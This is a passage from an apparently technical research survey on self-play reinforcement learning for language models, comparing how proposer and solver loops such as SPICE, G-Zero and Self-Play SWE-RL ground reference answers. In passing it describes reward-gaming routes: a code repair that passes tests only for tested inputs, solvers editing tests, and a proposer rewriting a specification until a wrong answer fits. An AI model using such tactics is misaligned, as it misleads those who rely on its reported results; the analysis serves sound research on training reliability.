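They describe this as a spiral. A negative reward makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote but doesn't indicate what to write instead, so the next proposals are more random and fail more often. How the proposer is updated probably matters too. Absolute Zero penalizes invalid programs much more heavily, at −1, but it subtracts the average reward before each update, which cancels the penalties if every proposal fails. Search Self-play doesn't subtract the average when it updates the proposer, so every failure pushes the model away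 from its current behavior.

### Answers from a document the solver doesn't see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage instead of an answer. The passage comes from one of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical, and the proposer writes a question whose answer is based on it. The solver must answer without the passage or a search engine. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts match the reference answer, and close to zero when all or none do.

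SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eleven benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. On three other models, SPICE beat the better of those two methods by 2.2 to 3.5 points. The benchmarks cover both mathematics and general knowledge, which suits SPICE's mixture of documents better than it suits a loop that practices only mathematics or code.

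Liu and colleagues also ran the loop without documents. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents (the main results give 44.9 for the full system). More than half of the improvement over the starting model therefore didn't depend on documents.

The documents also determined what the questions were about, so the remaining 3 points may not be due to more accurate references. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning. With only general ones, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. To separate the two effects, a developer could let the proposer read the documents but take the references from a majority vote.

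#### Questions that go beyond the text

How well a document supports a reference answer depends on how closely the question follows the text. An early version of the proposer used a passage about the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage gives as 3,475 km.

A later version used the same passage for a harder question. In it, an alien planet has a moon as wide as ours, 374,000 km away, that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. How far away is the star? The reference answer is 149,600,000 km, which the passage gives as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

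The correct calculation gives about 149,700,000 km. The mismatch with the reference answer is harmless in the published example because the question is multiple-choice and the other options are far from this value. If the proposer had asked for an exact number, a solver that calculated it correctly would probably have received no reward.

SPICE prompts the proposer to avoid facts that the document states directly and to ask about conclusions that take several steps. The more steps a question takes, the more its reference answer depends on the proposer's own reasoning, and the closer it comes to an ordinary claimed output. SPICE also prompts the proposer to solve its own question and, for questions without answer options, to look for other interpretations. But the training program accepts any question in the right format, with no equivalent of the document check in Search Self-play.

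#### A hint with nothing behind it

Giving the proposer information that the solver lacks isn't enough if the information has no outside source. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model answers with and without the hint, and training makes it favor the answer it gave with the hint. The proposer gets a higher reward when the hint makes the unaided answer less likely.

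However, a false hint can change an answer as much as a true one. If the hint for the counting task in the first section were "at most 7 leaves out 7", the second model might switch from 3 to 1, and training would then favor 1. The paper's theoretical guarantee of improvement holds only if few of these preferences are wrong.

### Bugs in working software

A working program is a better starting point than a document because its tests can show whether it still works. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to break real software and then repair it (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*).

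The proposer starts with a repository containing a project's code and tests, and works out how to run the tests. It then introduces a bug, for example by removing code or undoing an earlier change, and removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal it.

The solver receives the broken code and, as instructions, the test changes it needs to reverse. When it submits a repair, the training program restores the original test files and runs them, so the solver can't gain by editing the tests. Its reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

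The reference is therefore the behavior that the tests require, and a repair doesn't have to match the original code. The original code still proves that a solution exists, because it passed those tests before the bug was introduced. The training program deletes the project's history so the solver can't look up the solution.

Before accepting a bug, the training program confirms that some tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken version. If the bug involves several files, the program also restores each file separately and checks that at least one failing test passes again. If none does, it rejects the bug, because the change to that file wasn't needed to cause the failure.

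The same tests can also grade repairs of unplanned bugs. When a repair fails, the loop can give the solver the resulting code as a new task.

Self-play improved a 32-billion-parameter coding model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same repositories along with problem descriptions and tests people had prepared. Both benchmarks describe the problems in ordinary language, although the solver's only instructions during training were tests.

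Wei and colleagues emphasize that the method doesn't need people to describe bugs or supply the commands that run the tests. It still needs the projects' existing tests. The proposer can choose which test files to use, but only from the original repository.

A valid task may not be useful, as with the contrived theorems in Lean. When the prompt gave little guidance about what kind of bug to write, the proposer tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty, and not only for passing the checks, had almost no effect.

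The solver can read the tests used to grade its work, so the instructions and the reference can't differ much. But a repair can pass every test and still behave incorrectly in cases the tests don't cover. For instance, it could return the expected values for the tested inputs and fail on all others.

The original code proves that a repair exists, but the solver may not have enough information to find one. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a fixed teacher model attempts the same repairs as the solver, with the same budget. If the teacher succeeds where the solver fails, the task is probably hard rather than impossible.

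### When the question doesn't fit the answer

In another example from Lu and colleagues, an unfair question passes the document check. The answer was Otis Williams, the founder of the Motown group the Temptations, and the proposer's entire question was "Temptations singer". Williams was the only member of the group with his own page among the documents the proposer had found, so a checker limited to those documents could give the intended answer.

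The solver could search more widely. In one attempt it answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the group, and the training program marked this wrong. In another it answered Otis Williams and earned the reward.

Suppose a solver is equally likely to name any of five of the group's singers. Every answer is reasonable, but only a fifth of them match the reference, so the proposer earns 0.8 on average. A filter that keeps questions with one to seven matches out of eight would keep this one about 83% of the time. SPICE's reward has a similar weakness, since a question with two equally popular answers would often earn close to the maximum.

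The checker probably wouldn't catch this question using unrelated documents, because a random document is unlikely to mention another member of the Temptations. It might be better to also give the checker the results of a search for the question itself. When the solver searched for "Temptations singer", the first result was a page about Terry Weeks, another of the group's singers.

A bare claim based on a misreading of `<=` can do more harm, because the same mistake affects many other tasks. Preferring Otis Williams to David Ruffin affects very little else, so errors like that should behave more like random noise, at least until the proposer learns to write ambiguous questions.

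A misreading shared by the proposer and the checker can go undetected here too. Suppose a document reports that three players scored fewer than 10 points, and the proposer asks how many scored at most 10. The answer 3 matches the document but may be wrong, because other players may have scored exactly 10. A checker that also confuses "fewer than" with "at most" would approve it. The reverse happened in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, where the proposer rewrote the specification until a mistaken answer became correct.

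The main advantage over a bare claim is that the proposer leaves evidence that someone else can inspect.

| Reference | What an outsider could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | The answer, by solving the task again or running the code | The answer, if the outsider makes the same mistake |
| Known answer, with search results | Whether the results connect the question to the answer | Other answers that the results leave out |
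| Answer from a document | Whether the document states the answer or supports each step toward it | The proposer's working, or a question that is unclear without the document |
| Tests from a working repository | Whether the tests pass on the original code and fail on the broken code | Behavior that the tests don't cover |

Checking this evidence is often easier than solving the task. Someone who has never heard of Castle Drogo can confirm from two pages that Lutyens designed it and that he worked on the garden at Hestercombe. Ruling out other answers takes more work, because it means searching for pages that the proposer didn't find.

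When a task is based on a document, part of the check could be automatic. SPICE's prompts require the proposer to quote the parts of the document that support its answer, and a simple program could confirm that those quotations appear in the document. This would catch invented quotations, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one.
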